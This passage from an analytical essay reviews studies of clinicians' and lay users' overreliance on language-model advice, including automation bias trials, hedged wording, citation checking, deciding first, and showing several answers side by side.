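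AI errors can still mislead physicians who have been trained to look for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six invented cases. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group. If the errors didn't affect diagnoses in the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap in the three flawed cases was about 29 points.

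The trial attributes the gap to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. But the comparison group had good advice on every case, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also needed an untrained group to show whether the course helped.

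Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When a later one was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. The pharmacologist, though, also sees many correct doses before the first bad one.

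Evidence from clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell them apart did no better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not copy the model's text. That seems fair, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if its suggestions had matched what they would have written anyway. The comparison also cannot show what physicians did with the chatbot's wrong suggestions.

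### Expressions of uncertainty

A good remedy for overreliance lowers acceptance of wrong answers and leaves acceptance of right ones alone. Hedged wording certainly changes behaviour. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
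| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on expressing uncertainty, in which 404 people answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the model less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

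The rise in accuracy means that participants avoided more wrong answers than they lost right ones. In other settings, the balance depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right ones by five. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people avoid 100 wrong answers and lose 25 right ones. If only 50 are wrong, they avoid 10 and lose about 48, so the hedge does harm unless people look up the answers they reject.

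A hedge can do better if it appears mostly on wrong answers. Hedges placed without regard to the model's real confidence, as in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, would reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Even hedges that follow the model's confidence lead readers to reject some right answers. In the earlier example of 100 doses from a model with realistic discrimination, about 60 came with a hedge, and at least 38 of those were right. If only 4% of readers rely on an answer after "I'm not sure", readers will turn down about 36 right doses. The pharmacologist can recover them by opening the papers, but a patient asking about a headache usually has no such way to check.

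### Source links

Links to sources are supposed to let users check an answer themselves. The physicians in the CORA study had to do exactly that, since they rated every cited passage before giving a final answer. Their ratings carried real information. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the ratings went along with large changes in how they treated both good and bad advice:

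| Physician's view of the citations | Took up CORA's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who found no support rejected nearly all the wrong answers, but also 33 of 50 right ones. Those who found support accepted most of both. Citations therefore did not selectively reduce acceptance of wrong answers.

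Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the evidence that makes the answer correct. They argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. This is plausible, but the study does not prove it. The wrong-advice column contains only 48 decisions, every physician saw citations, and the study did not randomly vary citation quality. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, so their ratings may be partly a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

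Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Deciding first

Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. All 46 physicians in the CORA study did so, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so it is unclear whether committing first made this less common.

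Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. According to the summary in *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether its opinion came first or second, but the combination did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Clinicians could have improved by accepting more of the AI's right answers, fewer of its wrong ones, or both, so the summary doesn't show whether either order made them more selective.

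Deciding first takes time, and it makes little sense for the pharmacologist, who uses a model so that she does not have to read every paper first. But it gives the user an answer to compare with the model's. In the CORA study, at least 48 of the model's 92 wrong answers (52%) conflicted with the physician's first answer, as did 171 of its 644 right ones (27%). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that an answer needs another look, but a poor reason to reject the model's answer, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong even when the two disagreed.

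### Showing several answers

A product could create a similar signal without asking the user for an answer. It could ask the model the same question several times in different words and show any disagreement. One of the two people with symptoms of a brain bleed might have called for help if the screen had shown both pieces of advice.

This display would also cast doubt on many right answers. Judging by GPT-4.1's SimpleQA results in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, about a third of the right answers to the originally worded questions would appear beside a wrong answer or a refusal. Users who rejected an answer whenever they saw a disagreement would lose these right answers along with the errors. They could keep them by opening the source instead, which would only take time.

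The display also can't reveal an error that the model repeats under every wording, and five matching wrong answers may make the pharmacologist more confident than one would. Designers should therefore test what people do both when the answers agree and when they conflict, and include questions on which all the answers are wrong.
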